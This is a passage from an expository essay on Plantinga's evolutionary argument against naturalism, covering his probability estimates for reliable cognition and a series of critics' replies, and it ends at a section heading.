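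For the fifth step, Plantinga imagines a naturalist who goes to a laboratory at MIT to have her faculties tested. She would have to rely on those faculties to believe that the laboratory exists and that it gave her a good result. Thomas Reid had made the same point when he said it would be ridiculous to settle whether a man is honest by asking him.

Philosophers dispute these later steps, but the argument can't start without the first one.

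### Four ways that belief might relate to behaviour

Most people assume that their own beliefs are largely true. To set that assumption aside, Plantinga imagines a population on a planet like Earth. These creatures form beliefs, reason and change their minds, and they evolved without guidance from God or anyone else. Their survival is good evidence that their ancestors behaved in ways that suited their surroundings. Whether it is also evidence that their beliefs are true depends on how belief and behaviour are connected, and Plantinga distinguishes four possibilities.

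A creature's beliefs might have no effect on its behaviour, a view called epiphenomenalism. T. H. Huxley, Darwin's ally, compared consciousness to a locomotive's steam whistle, which doesn't help to drive the engine. On this view, nerve impulses move the creature's body, and its beliefs merely accompany them. False beliefs then do no harm, so selection can't remove them. *An Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism*, Plantinga's notes for a 1996 lecture, describes a creature that believes it is at an elegant Oxford dinner while it is fighting off crocodiles in a swamp. If nothing steers beliefs towards the truth, a large set of them is unlikely to be mostly true, so Plantinga rates the probability of R, the claim that the creature's cognitive faculties are reliable, as low.

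Their beliefs might instead cause behaviour, but not because of what they are about. Plantinga calls this semantic epiphenomenalism. He assumes that nearly all naturalists are also materialists, who hold that human beings are material objects without souls. For a materialist, a belief is presumably a structure in the brain, with physical properties such as how many neurons it contains, how fast they fire and how they connect to muscles. These properties can obviously move muscles, but it is less clear that what the belief is about makes any difference. A dictionary can hold a door open because it is heavy, even if every definition in it is wrong. If beliefs work like that, selection can improve their effects on behaviour without making them truer, and R is again improbable.

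Another possibility is that the content of creatures' beliefs affects their behaviour but makes them less fit, so that they would do better with no beliefs. Plantinga thinks reliability is improbable in this case too, but he considers the case so unlikely that he leaves it out of his calculation.

Finally, the content of their beliefs might affect their behaviour and help them survive. This is the common-sense view, and Quine's argument assumes such a connection. Plantinga accepts that R is more probable on this view, but argues that R is still less probable than people expect.

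### Paul, the tiger and the witches

He illustrates the point with Paul, a prehistoric man who sees a hungry tiger coming. Paul had better run. We naturally suppose that he will run because he wants to live and believes that the tiger is dangerous. But behaviour results from beliefs and desires together, so many other combinations would have the same effect:

- He would love to be eaten, but thinks this tiger is unlikely to do it and runs off to find a better one.
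- He takes the tiger for a big friendly cat and wants to pet it, but believes that the way to pet it is to run away from it.
- He thinks the tiger is an illusion that he often sees, and has decided to run a mile whenever it appears, to keep his weight down.
- He thinks the tiger is the starting signal for a race that he wants to win.

In each case Paul escapes even though he is badly wrong about the tiger.

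The example covers only one action. Plantinga concedes that it is harder to see how a creature's behaviour as a whole could succeed if most of its beliefs were false. For example, if Paul always runs away from animals he wants to pet, he will never pet a dog. Plantinga replies that beliefs can be false in a systematic way. Suppose Paul thinks everything is conscious, and can only think of a tree as "that conscious being with the branches". His belief that the conscious being with the branches has ripe fruit is false, because there is no such being, but he still gets the fruit. Similarly, a tribe might think that everything is a witch, and believe that this witch is good to eat and that one is likely to eat them. If they attribute the right properties to each witch, they will do as well as anyone else, although nearly all their beliefs are false.

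An obvious objection is that the tribe is right about almost everything except the witches. Plantinga answers in a footnote to the 2000 version that we can remove even this loose accuracy from the example. Instead of thinking that a witch is red, the tribe might think that the witch has another witch inside it, and happen to think this only of red things. They would then be wrong about the properties too, and would still pick the right fruit.

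The witch example shows that a false system of beliefs could guide action as well as a true one, but not how likely selection is to produce such a system. The tribe's beliefs also have to differ wherever something important differs, such as whether fruit is ripe, so their brains must carry as much information about the world as ours do. At this stage Plantinga concludes only that successful behaviour is "at best a third-rate reason" for thinking that one's beliefs are mostly true because, he argues, for every useful true belief we can easily think of a false one that would be useful in the same circumstances. He adds a real example that he expects naturalists to accept, religious belief, which is nearly universal and which many naturalists think is useful but false.

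### The weighted average

To combine the possibilities, Plantinga lets C stand for the view that the content of beliefs affects behaviour, and −C for the view that it doesn't. Both kinds of epiphenomenalism fall under −C. A standard rule of probability then gives:

P(R/N&E) = P(R/N&E&C) × P(C/N&E) + P(R/N&E&−C) × P(−C/N&E)

This is an average of the probability of R if content matters and its probability if content doesn't, weighted by how likely each view is. He puts the probability of R at 0.9 if content matters, which he regards as a generous concession, and at 0.2 if it doesn't. He then has to estimate how likely it is that content matters, given naturalism and evolution. The philosopher Robert Cummins had called semantic epiphenomenalism the "received view", and Plantinga finds it very hard to see how a materialist could avoid it. He therefore gives −C a probability of 0.7 and C a probability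 of 0.3:

P(R/N&E) = 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.27 + 0.14 = 0.41

If creatures like us evolved without God on 1,000 planets, then by these figures the content of their beliefs would affect their behaviour on 300 of the planets. The creatures would have reliable faculties on 270 of those 300 planets and on 140 of the other 700, or 410 in all.

Plantinga calls the idea of calculating such a thing "laughable" and offers his numbers only as rough estimates. He also says that they can change a good deal without much effect on the result. If reliability is certain when content matters, for example, the result rises only to 0.44. But if C and −C are equally likely, it rises to 0.55, above the 0.5 cutoff he uses for "low". With his other figures unchanged, the result passes 0.5 once the probability of C exceeds 3/7, or about 43%.

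Much of the argument therefore depends on whether materialists can explain how content affects behaviour. Plantinga considers Fred Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988) one of the most promising attempts. He rejects it partly because it implies that nobody can have two different beliefs that are logically equivalent. In ordinary geometry, a triangle has three equal sides if and only if it has three equal angles, but a child might believe that a triangle has equal sides without believing that it has equal angles. Even if this objection is right, it doesn't show that every other attempt will fail.

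In the 1996 notes, Plantinga admitted that the argument for a low estimate "is pretty weak" and suggested that the sensible response might be to call the probability inscrutable. According to the second step of his argument, the naturalist would still have a defeater.

### The argument from materialism

Plantinga's later versions include a second argument for a low probability, which begins as a reply to an objection. He had said that a brain structure with the same physical properties but a different content would move the body in the same way. A materialist can object that this is impossible if having a certain content just is having certain physical properties. In that case, content affects behaviour because those physical properties do. In his opening statement for the online debate *Naturalism vs. Evolution* (Internet Infidels, 2007), Plantinga calls the objection sensible but argues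 that it doesn't help.

The objection relies on reductive materialism, the view that having a certain content is the same thing as having some combination of physical properties, probably a very complicated one. Suppose the physical properties that make up the content of a creature's belief help it to survive. Plantinga asks how likely the belief is to be true in that case. He argues that the physical properties send the same signals to the muscles whether the belief is true or false, so the belief's content helps to cause the behaviour but its truth does not.

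Non-reductive materialists hold that content is a new property that appears when a brain structure becomes complex enough. It depends on the structure's physical properties but isn't identical with them. In *Against "Sensible" Naturalism*, his reply to the philosopher Paul Draper in the same debate, Plantinga (2007) argues that this view has the same problem. He imagines that the first creature ever to have a belief was a tiny worm, a member of the species *C. elegans*. A structure in its nervous system made it move in useful ways, and by some law of nature the same structure also had a content. Selection preserved the structure because of the movements. Plantinga sees nothing in naturalism to suggest that the law would give the structure a true content, or even one about the worm's surroundings. He compares this with dreaming, when someone's brain may be in a useful state while she falsely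 believes she is climbing a cliff in Yosemite.

Draper had argued that false beliefs would lead to harmful behaviour, using the example of a man in a bath with an alligator. In reply, Plantinga distinguishes beliefs from what he calls indicators, internal states that vary with conditions and help to control the body's response. Human bodies have indicators for blood pressure and salt levels, but people usually have no beliefs about either. Likewise, the bather needs a state in his nervous system that registers the alligator and gets him out of the bath. Plantinga thinks he could get out while believing that the alligator is a mermaid, or that he is sitting under a tree eating mangoes. He even allows, for the sake of argument, that the content of this false belief makes the man jump out. On his view, the laws that connect brain states with contents could just as well match useful behaviour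 with false contents as with true ones.

If truth makes no difference to whether a belief is useful, Plantinga concludes, any given belief is as likely to be false as true. He therefore gives each one a probability of about 0.5. A creature with reliable faculties must have at least three true beliefs out of every four, by his minimum standard. If it has 1,000 beliefs, and the truth of one has no bearing on the truth of the others, the chance of meeting that standard is the chance of getting at least 750 heads in 1,000 tosses of a fair coin. It falls quickly as the number of beliefs grows:

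| Number of independent beliefs | Chance that at least three quarters are true |
|---|---|
| 4 | 31% |
| 20 | 2% |
| 100 | about 3 in 10 million |
| 1,000 | about 7 × 10^−59 |

Plantinga gives the last figure as less than 10^−58, and credits the calculation to the mathematician Paul Zwier.

Real beliefs are not independent. Someone who believes there is a tiger nearby will also believe there is an animal nearby, and if the first belief is true, so is the second. In his reply to Draper, Plantinga says that even if the beliefs depend on each other as much as possible, the probability of R can't be greater than a half. This is correct if the beliefs must all be true or all be false, but in general the upper limit is two thirds. For example, if there is a two-thirds chance that exactly three quarters of the beliefs are true, and otherwise none are, each belief can still have an even chance of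 being true. The tiny figure therefore comes from assuming independence. Without that assumption, an even chance for each belief still leaves R far from assured, but does not make it astronomically unlikely.

The figure of 0.5 matters even more. If each of 1,000 independent beliefs had an 80% chance of being true, reliability would be almost certain by the same method. Plantinga can use 0.5 only if what a brain state does for an animal is unrelated to what the state means. Some philosophers deny that the two are unrelated. In *Plantinga's Evolutionary Argument*, Law (2012) thinks it very plausible that content and behaviour are conceptually linked.

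The second argument also affects the calculation Plantinga makes earlier in the same chapter. There he gives reliability a probability of 0.9 if content affects behaviour. Content does affect behaviour on reductive materialism, but in the second argument he gives reliability a probability of almost zero. If that argument is right, materialists can't rely on the 0.9, and the figure of 0.41 is much too high for them.

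### What Plantinga does not claim

Plantinga objects to the combination of evolution with the absence of God, not to evolution itself. The philosopher John Wilkins had taken "naturalism" to mean that everything about human beings evolved. In a reply quoted on Wilkins's blog in *Plantinga's EAAN Revisited* (the initials stand for "evolutionary argument against naturalism"), Plantinga said he had no objection to naturalism in that sense. Someone who believes in God can suppose that God guided evolution to produce creatures capable of knowledge. He argues that random mutation doesn't rule this out, because biologists call mutations random when they don't arise in response to an organism's needs, and God could still have arranged them.

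Plantinga thinks the argument counts against naturalism itself. He sees no serious alternative to evolution for a naturalist, so if naturalism is true, evolution very probably is too. He concludes that a naturalist who follows the argument can't rationally keep naturalism by giving up evolution.

Plantinga thinks that our faculties are largely reliable, though less so in the more speculative parts of physics and when emotions such as envy or hatred interfere. The low probability of R applies on the assumption that N and E are true, and he believes that N is false. In his view, even a naturalist should withhold judgment about R rather than deny it, much as the space traveller should with the radio.

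Plantinga also doesn't require people to prove that their faculties are reliable before trusting them. He largely agrees with Reid, who objected to David Hume's demand that we use reason to justify trusting the senses, since both came "out of the same shop". Plantinga thinks the problem arises when someone accepts an account of her mind's origin and sees that it gives no assurance that her faculties are reliable. So he accepts that many people who don't believe in God know a great deal, and thinks they would lose that knowledge only if they worked out the consequences of their unbelief.

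Like other debunking arguments, the main argument leaves open whether the belief it attacks is true. In the 1996 notes, Plantinga described it as an argument for "the irrationality of N, not for its falsehood".

### How the argument changed

The 1993 book also argued that naturalism and evolution are probably not both true. Fitelson and Sober (1998), in *Plantinga's Probability Arguments Against Evolutionary Naturalism*, explain that this "preliminary argument" used Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new information. Suppose someone starts by giving N and E together a 50% chance of being true, and thinks R has a probability of 0.41 if both are true and 0.9 otherwise. If she then learns that R is true, she should lower the chance of N and E to 0.41 / (0.41 + 0.9), or about 31%. Plantinga later credited Fitelson and Sober with helping him see a mistake in his argument.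 He had confused the probability of R before considering the evidence with its probability given what we already know. He published a correction in 2000 and said that the main argument was unaffected.

He also shortened the list of possible relations between belief and behaviour. The 1993 book had five, the 1996 notes had four, and the 2007 opening statement had only C and −C. The four-part list reappears in *Evolution versus Naturalism*, which Bailey's *Papers by Alvin Plantinga* dates to 2010.

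The 2000 version extended the argument beyond convinced naturalists to people who are agnostic about the mind's origin. Plantinga began with Hume, who thought that nobody could know how the world or the human mind originated. On Hume's view, God might have made the world, or it might have grown from a comet as a plant grows from a seed. Someone with no idea which of these stories is true can't say how likely her faculties are to be reliable, so Plantinga concluded that she has a defeater too.

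In 2002 James Beilby edited *Naturalism Defeated?*, a volume of essays by critics with replies from Plantinga. One of the essays, Merricks's *Conditional Probability and Defeat* (2002), still gave the probability in the first premise as "low or inscrutable". But the emphasis had shifted away from stories like that of Paul and the tiger. According to a review of *Naturalism Defeated?*, the crucial reason for the premise seems to be that selection acts on behaviour, and it is very hard for a materialist to explain how a belief's content could affect behaviour. The argument that each belief has an even chance of being true develops this idea and is meant to hold even if content does affect behaviour.

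Plantinga published two further versions in 2011. In "Content and Natural Selection", he broadened N to include the view that something like God exists but has no effect on what happens in the world, since such a God could not have guided evolution. In *Where the Conflict Really Lies*, he gave a short statement of the argument, which *The Self-Defeat of Naturalism* quotes. Its first premise is that the probability of reliable faculties, given naturalism and evolution, is low. Neels (2021), in *Interpreting the Probabilities in Plantinga's Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism*, states the premise in the same way. This premise is harder to defend than the earlier one, that the probability is "low or inscrutable", because a reader who thinks nobody can estimate the probability has no reason to accept that it is low.

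## Replies to Plantinga's probabilities, 1996 to 2023

Plantinga's argument starts from the claim that reliable faculties are improbable if naturalism and evolution are both true. Many of his critics granted this for the sake of argument and attacked the later steps. Others, including the philosopher Evan Fales in a 1996 article, thought he had estimated the probability badly.

### Reliability by subject

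R is the claim that the great bulk of our beliefs are true. In *Plantinga's Probability Arguments Against Evolutionary Naturalism*, Fitelson and Sober accept R but object that it leaves out most of what needs explaining, because people are much more reliable on some subjects than on others. They would replace R with a list, R₁, R₂ and so on, each giving our degree of reliability on one subject. They think evolution makes the general pattern unsurprising, since we would expect an evolved mind to be good at practical matters that affect survival and less good at philosophy, theology and theoretical science.

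Plantinga did not object to the list, and he divides beliefs by subject himself in *Evolution versus Naturalism*. He says there that even if useful behaviour made reliable faculties likely, this would not extend to abstract mathematics. He jokes that only "the occasional assistant professor of logic" has to prove Gödel's theorems in order to reproduce. Once both sides divide beliefs this way, a low estimate for one subject doesn't carry over to the rest, so someone could think that reliability is improbable in metaphysics but probable for sight and memory.

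Suppose that evolution gives each item on a list of 100 a probability of 99%, and that the items are independent. The probability that all of them are true is then 0.99^100, or about 37%, and it keeps falling as the list grows. Any good theory gives a low probability to a sufficiently detailed description of the facts, so we learn little from a low figure until we ask whether a rival theory does better. Fitelson and Sober doubt that traditional theism does, because it isn't obvious why a God who made human minds in his own image would give them systematic biases. According to *Biblical and Theistic Arguments Against the Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism* (Nieminen, Boudry and colleagues, 2017), William Ramsey similarly argues that evolution produces imperfect solutions that work, so it predicts some unreliable thinking, which we would not expect from an intelligent designer. But Plantinga's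 main argument doesn't need theism to make better predictions, so these are mostly objections to his view that theism explains our reliability.

### Using a false belief twice

Paul's false belief about the tiger has to work only once. Fales asked what would happen if a caveman kept relying on such beliefs. In his example, quoted in Lemos's *A Defense of Naturalistic Naturalized Epistemology* (2003), Freddy is carrying a heavy rock that he believes is light and soft. He nearly steps on a puff adder and, because he also believes that light, soft things kill adders, drops the rock on it and survives. When a warthog later charges him, he climbs onto the rock and dances, because he believes that dancing on something light drives warthogs away. Freddy's errors happened to cancel out when he met the adder, but nothing ensured that his later errors would. Fales concluded that sound reasoning turns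 true beliefs into suitable actions, but that no general method does this for false beliefs.

Law, in *Plantinga's Belief-Cum-Desire Argument Refuted*, develops this into an argument about ways of forming beliefs. He agrees that the right desire can make almost any single false belief harmless, but argues that no set of desires will do this for all the beliefs an unreliable method produces. For example, a creature might always expect the opposite of what it has observed. It sees that others live if they eat, and concludes that eating would kill it. If it wants to die, it will eat, so its mistake does no harm. But it also sees that those who hunt get food, and concludes that it will get food by not hunting. Because it wants food as a way of dying, it stays at home and starves, so its desire to die does not make this second mistake harmless.

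Plantinga answered Fales by imagining another tribe, whose members believe that God created everything else and can refer to things only by phrases such as "the tiger creature approaching me". He adopts Bertrand Russell's analysis of such phrases, on which "the tiger creature is dangerous" means that there is exactly one such creature and it is dangerous. A creature here is something created by God, so if God doesn't exist, there are no creatures and all the tribe's beliefs are false. Yet its members can reason from these beliefs just as we reason from ours, and they conclude that they should keep away from the tiger creature and pick fruit from the apple-tree creature.

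The example of the tribe is a good answer to the claim that false beliefs must lead to chaos. It also works against Law's argument, because the tribe's reasoning is orderly. But the tribe succeeds only because its beliefs have the same structure as a set of true ones, with an added part that makes no difference to action. This raises the question of why evolution would produce the added part.

Fitelson and Sober raise this problem in a more general form. They argue that Plantinga treats selection as if it acted on every variant we can conceive of, when it acts only on those that exist. A machine gun would protect a zebra from lions better than running away does, but zebras don't have machine guns because no ancestral zebra had one for selection to favour. Similarly, being able to imagine useful false beliefs doesn't show that any of our ancestors had them. Fitelson and Sober see no reason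 to think that anyone could show that systems of belief like the witch tribe's were available for selection to act on.

Lemos gives a reason to think that our early ancestors did not conceive of things as divinely created. They were probably concerned with thoughts like "that's food" and "that's dangerous". Someone who calls a tiger "that" isn't committed to any view about who made it, and the idea of a divine creator seems too sophisticated for such a mind. Law has a related argument about perception. Suppose a species saw the shapes of things correctly but was always wrong about their positions. The most obvious way to evolve such a system would be to start with one that got both right, then add a mechanism to alter the perceived positions and change the animals' desires to compensate, but this addition would bring no benefit.

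These are guesses about minds that nobody can examine. But Plantinga also has to guess that useful false belief systems were about as likely to evolve as useful true ones, and his examples don't support that guess.

Fales and Ramsey also argued more directly that accuracy must have helped. Boudry and Vlerick report that Fales argued, as Wilkins and Griffiths later did, that because brains use energy, the machinery for forming beliefs is unlikely to have evolved unless it affected behaviour. This counts against the view that beliefs have no effects, but not against semantic epiphenomenalism. Ramsey argued, according to the review of *Naturalism Defeated?* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, that the best explanation of why some creatures regularly find food, avoid predators and spot mates is that they steer by accurate maps of where things are and how they are moving.

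Plantinga replied to Ramsey, Fales and Jerry Fodor in much the same way. He said that naturalists must first explain how a belief's content could affect behaviour at all, and that every attempt has failed. The reviewer objects that neither he nor his critics in the volume discuss Ruth Millikan's theory, which offers such an explanation. Roughly, Millikan holds that a belief's content is the condition that had to obtain for earlier beliefs of that kind to help their owners. Plantinga could accept that brains contain accurate maps, since he allows that indicators guide the body, but he denies that beliefs have to share their accuracy.

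### What an even chance assumes

Cross, in *On Plantinga on Belief in Naturalism*, points out that recent versions of Plantinga's argument leave out the stories about cavemen and witches and instead assume that each belief has an even chance of being true. To reach his tiny figure for 1,000 beliefs, Plantinga also has to assume that the truth of each belief is independent of the truth of the others.

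But a single mechanism produces many beliefs. If someone's eyes work well, thousands of her beliefs about nearby objects will be true, and if they work badly, many of them will be false together. Suppose that a creature has ten mechanisms, each of which produces a tenth of its beliefs. Each is either always right or always wrong, with an even chance of either, independently of the others. For at least three quarters of the creature's beliefs to be true, at least eight mechanisms must be right. There are 45 ways for exactly eight to be right, 10 ways for nine and 1 way for all ten:

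(45 + 10 + 1) / 2^10 = 56 / 1,024 ≈ 5%

With four mechanisms the chance is 31%, and with one it is 50%, though each belief still has an even chance of being true in both cases. The beliefs of Plantinga's tribes are dependent in this way, because a single mistake, about witches or about God, makes them all false together. He can't use the tribes to show how most of a creature's beliefs could be false and then count the beliefs as independent.

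Complete ignorance about a creature's reliability doesn't justify the tiny figure either. If we treat every level of reliability from 0% to 100% as equally likely, each of the creature's beliefs has an even chance of being true. But if it has 1,000 beliefs, every number of true ones from 0 to 1,000 is equally likely, so the chance that at least 750 are true is 251/1,001, or about 25%.

All of these results are still too low to reassure a naturalist. Changing the assumed 50% chance makes more difference. If each of the ten mechanisms has an 80% chance of being right, the chance that at least eight are right rises from 5% to 68%.

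Fitelson and Sober think Plantinga arrived at the even chance by misreading a point on which he agrees with Patricia Churchland, that selection acts on behaviour and not separately on whether beliefs are true. This implies that among beliefs that produce useful behaviour, the true ones are no more likely to spread than the false ones. But true beliefs in general may still be more likely to spread than false ones. They compare this with a barometer reading, which adds no information about whether it will rain if we already know a storm is approaching. If we don't know, a low reading makes rain more likely.

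An example with numbers shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that 100 true beliefs and 100 false ones arise in a population, and that 80 of the true ones but only 20 of the false ones lead to useful behaviour. Selection preserves 90% of the useful beliefs and 10% of the others, whether or not they are true. The survivors are:

true: 80 × 0.9 + 20 × 0.1 = 74

false: 20 × 0.9 + 80 × 0.1 = 26

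Nearly three quarters of the surviving beliefs are true, although selection acted only on behaviour. Plantinga would question the assumption that true beliefs are useful more often than false ones. But he would then need a separate argument that truth and usefulness are unrelated, because this doesn't follow from selection acting on behaviour.

Marques Segundo (2023), in *Darwin's doubt or Plantinga's conviction*, concludes that Plantinga has assumed what he set out to prove. Take the belief that there is a predator nearby, and suppose that there really is one half of the time. Let h be the probability that the creature has this belief when a predator is there, and f the probability that it has it when there is none. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the belief is true, when the creature has it, is:

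h / (h + f)

A fairly reliable creature might have an h of 0.95 and an f of 0.05, which gives a 95% chance that its belief is true. The chance is 50% only if h and f are equal, which means that the creature believes a predator is present just as often when there isn't one as when there is. So in this case an even chance of truth implies that the creature's beliefs about predators have no connection with predators, and is therefore not a neutral starting point.

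Marques Segundo also imagines a historian who learns that an obscure mathematician claimed to have proved ten theorems. Knowing nothing else about him, the historian gives each proof an even chance of being correct. He calculates a chance of about 0.1% that all ten are correct, and declares the mathematician unreliable without reading a proof. Plantinga requires only three quarters of the beliefs to be true, but by that standard the mathematician's chance is still only 5%, and dismissing him on that basis is just as absurd.

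A reviewer of the article objected that Plantinga is describing the first creature to form a belief, so there was not yet any belief-forming mechanism whose reliability anyone could assume. Marques Segundo answers that a man with very poor sight and trembling arms is an unreliable archer even if he has never shot an arrow. This shows that a mechanism can be unreliable before anyone uses it. His charge of circularity is a little too strong, though, because Plantinga bases the even chance on his view that the content of a belief has nothing to do with what the brain state does. If that view is right, we would expect h and f to be roughly equal, but otherwise the figure of 0.5 has no support.

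### Whether any content can go with any brain state

Cross explains how much Plantinga's later argument requires. If a brain state occurs only when a tiger is near, and makes a creature flee, Plantinga has to say that, as far as we know, the state is as likely to be the belief that it is raining, or that unicorns exist, as a belief about tigers.

Law (2012), in *Naturalism, Evolution, and True Belief*, argues from our concept of belief that natural selection preserves true beliefs even though it acts only on behavior. Suppose a thirsty man will survive only if he walks five miles south to the nearest water, and a state in his brain, together with his strong desire for water, makes him walk there. Law argues that this state is much more likely to be the belief that there is water five miles south than the belief that there is water five miles north. The man who survives therefore probably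 has a true belief, while a man whose brain state sends him north probably has a false one and dies.

In Law's view, behaviour only partly determines content. He compares content to a points system in which a state needs 30 points to count as a certain belief. Causing one kind of behaviour might add 20 points, and a property unrelated to behaviour might add 15. A state with both has 35 points, so it counts as that belief. If it also has a property that subtracts 12 points, it has only 23 and doesn't count. So the man who walks south might have some other belief, but that would be unusual.

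The argument also works if semantic epiphenomenalism is true. The state that makes the man walk south probably means that there is water to the south, even if its meaning plays no part in making him walk. Fitelson and Sober had already shown that two things can go together without either causing the other. In some human populations, for example, the same gene causes both anaemia and resistance to malaria. If brain events cause both beliefs and actions, true beliefs and successful actions might go together in the same way. In a note to an unpublished paper of 1994, Plantinga himself said that the probability of R was inscrutable in that case, rather than low.

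Law offered the link between content and behaviour only as a suggestion. Miller (2014), in *Response to Stephen Law on the Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism*, argues that this isn't enough. He imagines that security cameras have filmed a man called Liam at the scene of a robbery. If Liam had a criminal identical twin, we could explain the film without supposing that Liam was the robber. But this doesn't help Liam unless there is some reason to believe in the twin. If L stands for Law's link, the rule of probability that Plantinga used gives:

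P(R/N&E) = P(R/N&E&L) × P(L/N&E) + P(R/N&E&−L) × P(−L/N&E)

If reliability is very unlikely without the link, the second product is close to zero. Law then needs the link to be probable given naturalism and evolution, and reliability to be probable given the link. If those probabilities are 0.8 and 0.9, the first product is 0.72. If both are 0.5, it is only 0.25.

Miller argues that the link's probability can't be more than 0.25. He sees no reason to think Law's link more probable than an opposite link, which would make beliefs that cause useful behaviour less likely to be true, and he thinks there is probably no link of either kind. This estimate is unconvincing because, if the opposite link held, a thirsty man's walking south to water would be evidence that he believes there is no water there, which doesn't fit anyone's ordinary concept of belief. Also, if Law's link is part of what we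 mean by "belief", it holds whether or not God exists, so naturalists would not be adding a speculative claim about the world, as Liam's lawyer does.

Miller's stronger objection concerns how strong the link is. A weak link might raise the probability of true beliefs without making them common. A very strong one would make Paul's odd beliefs about the tiger impossible, but they seem possible. Law can propose a link of intermediate strength, but he doesn't show that it would be strong enough. He also assumes that the man wants water. If the man wanted to avoid water, the same walk would suggest that he thought the water was to the north. To rule out such combinations of belief and desire, we have to look at how the man behaves in many situations, as Fales and Law do in their other arguments.

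Boudry and Vlerick attack Plantinga's claim that a belief with the same physical properties but a different content would have had the same effect. Plantinga compares the belief to a ball that breaks a window. The ball may be a birthday present, but that isn't why the glass breaks. Boudry and Vlerick reply that changing a belief's content isn't as easy as making a ball a present, which leaves the ball itself unchanged. If someone swaps the labels on a calculator's 3 and 4 keys, it still adds correctly, but this doesn't show that its workings are independent of what the keys mean. The key now labelled "4" still enters a three, because its meaning comes from how it connects to the circuits. Similarly, they argue, a brain state can't acquire an unrelated content while keeping all its connections.

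A state's connections may not completely determine its content. For example, a belief about a "tiger creature" has much the same effects as our belief about a tiger. But the connections give us a reason to think that a state that tracks tigers and causes an animal to flee is not about unicorns.

In *Where the Conflict Really Lies*, Plantinga defends the comparison by arguing that we can learn from asking what would follow from an impossibility. Even if a belief's physical properties could not have gone with a different content, he thinks we can still ask what would have happened if they had. Cross points out that Plantinga took a different view in "Content and Natural Selection", published the same year. There he said that if content properties are physical properties, there is no reason to deny that content helps to cause behaviour. Cross agrees, and the point weakens the case, at least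 for reductive materialists, for the 70% probability that Plantinga gave to the view that content has no effect.

Plantinga's fallback is that a brain state's physical properties cause the same behaviour, and that this behaviour is equally useful, whether the state's content is true or false. Boudry and Vlerick agree that the behaviour is the same but deny that it is equally useful. A man who believes a mushroom is safe will eat it whether or not he is right, but if he is wrong, it may kill him.

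In reply to Fales, Plantinga also pointed out that a belief can be about something and still be wrong about it, as when someone mistakes a beech for an elm. But people who make this mistake will do worse if anything depends on which tree it is, and otherwise the mistake doesn't matter to selection.

Plantinga can still say that an animal's indicators guide its body and that its beliefs don't. He notes that animals need some way of tracking predators and food, but that they don't need true beliefs, or any beliefs at all, to do this, since bacteria manage without them. Boudry and Vlerick reply that most organisms live perfectly well without wings, but it doesn't follow that a bird can, because its ancestors came to depend on flight. Similarly, once animals use beliefs to guide their actions, false ones can harm them. This answers the argument from bacteria, but it assumes that beliefs do guide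 our actions. Most people, including most naturalists, would accept that assumption, and the replies from Law and from Boudry and Vlerick explain how a naturalist can. Those replies don't prove it, but they make an even chance of truth hard to defend for beliefs about water, mushrooms and tigers.

### Numbers without a model

Tyler Wunder has argued that many of Plantinga's probability claims face a problem because Plantinga wants them to be about objective probabilities and also holds that God's existence is either necessary or impossible. If God exists in every possible world, naturalism is impossible and its objective probability is zero. The usual way to calculate the probability of R given N and E is to divide the probability of all three together by the probability of N and E, which would then be zero. Wunder discussed these problems with Plantinga and concluded that Plantinga's replies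 don't avoid most of them.

Marques Segundo proposes a more practical test, because natural selection needs variation and all the creatures in Plantinga's example are equally reliable. Suppose instead that some members of a population have mechanisms that are right more than 90% of the time, some have mechanisms that are right half the time, and others do worse. It may be possible for the least accurate to be the fittest, but that doesn't make it likely. If possibility were enough, we could also conclude that our ancestors probably evolved without colour vision, since it isn't strictly necessary for fitness.

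To reach a real conclusion, biologists would build an optimality model. They would list the mechanisms that the animals could have, estimate how much energy each uses and how much harm its errors do, and work out which leaves the most descendants. An unreliable mechanism could leave the most if it saved enough energy. Plantinga offers no such model. Marques Segundo makes the same complaint about most of the philosophers who think that selection favours truth, including Quine, Dennett and Fodor, exempting only Christopher Stephens.

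## Whether doubt about one's own mind can be answered

Suppose those replies fail, and the probability that our faculties are reliable, given only that we evolved without God, is 0.41. Plantinga still has to show that this figure gives a person reason to stop trusting her faculties, and that she then has no way to regain that trust.

### Instruments from doubtful makers

To support the first of these claims, Plantinga compares our faculties to instruments. In his example, a woman buys a thermometer, then learns that the factory's owner hates modern technology and makes at least some of his products unreliable. She can't say how likely it is that hers works. It reads 30 degrees Fahrenheit, and she has no other information about the temperature. Plantinga thinks she shouldn't believe the reading. She is in the same position as the space traveller with the alien radio.

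Plantinga treats minds in the same way. If someone believes that scientists from Alpha Centauri are feeding her mostly false beliefs as an experiment, she has a reason to doubt what she believes. He adds that she also has this reason if she has merely considered the story and can't say how probable it is.

The thermometer and radio examples are convincing only because the owners know nothing about the devices except their doubtful origin. If the radio correctly described the contents of the traveller's own spaceship, item by item, she would reasonably begin to trust it without finding out who made it. The thermometer's owner could put it in melting ice and see whether it reads 32 degrees. Trenton Merricks made the related objection that if we change the examples to resemble the naturalist's real situation, it is no longer obvious that she has a defeater (summarised in the review of *Naturalism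 Defeated?* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews).

In *Plantinga's Probability Arguments Against Evolutionary Naturalism*, Fitelson and Sober say that a person should judge her reliability by all her evidence. The chance of drawing the seven of diamonds from a full deck is 1 in 52, but someone who draws it and has good evidence that the deck wasn't rigged accepts that something improbable happened. Similarly, evolution might have produced reliable minds even though this was improbable. Plantinga wrote in 1993 that the believer in naturalism and evolution has "no other information" about whether her faculties are reliable. Fitelson and Sober point out that he never defends this assumption, although his argument depends on it.

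They also deny that an unknown probability is a reason for doubt. Many people who understand special relativity couldn't say how probable it is given that birds fly, but that doesn't mean they should give it up. This example is less persuasive, because the flight of birds has nothing to do with relativity, while the origin of a faculty clearly matters to whether it works. Their objection about other evidence doesn't depend on this example.

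Even a good reason to doubt R, the claim that the great bulk of our beliefs are true, might not be a reason to doubt everything we believe. Fitelson and Sober observe that a reason to doubt that 90% of our beliefs are true needn't be a reason to doubt that 50% are. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, James Van Cleve also asked why a defeater for R should be a defeater for everything else. Plantinga answered with the principle that if someone has an undefeated reason to doubt that a source is reliable, she has a defeater for any belief she thinks comes only from that source.

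Dogramaci (2022), in *Evolutionary Explanations of Our Reliability*, gives some support to the principle by arguing that a person can't justifiably hold many beliefs on a topic while admitting that her brain isn't especially reliable about it. But how much she should give up depends on how unreliable she thinks she is. If she learns that she is right 80% of the time instead of 90%, she can keep most of her opinions and hold them less firmly. She would have to abandon them all only if her faculties were little better than guesswork.

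### Ten checks

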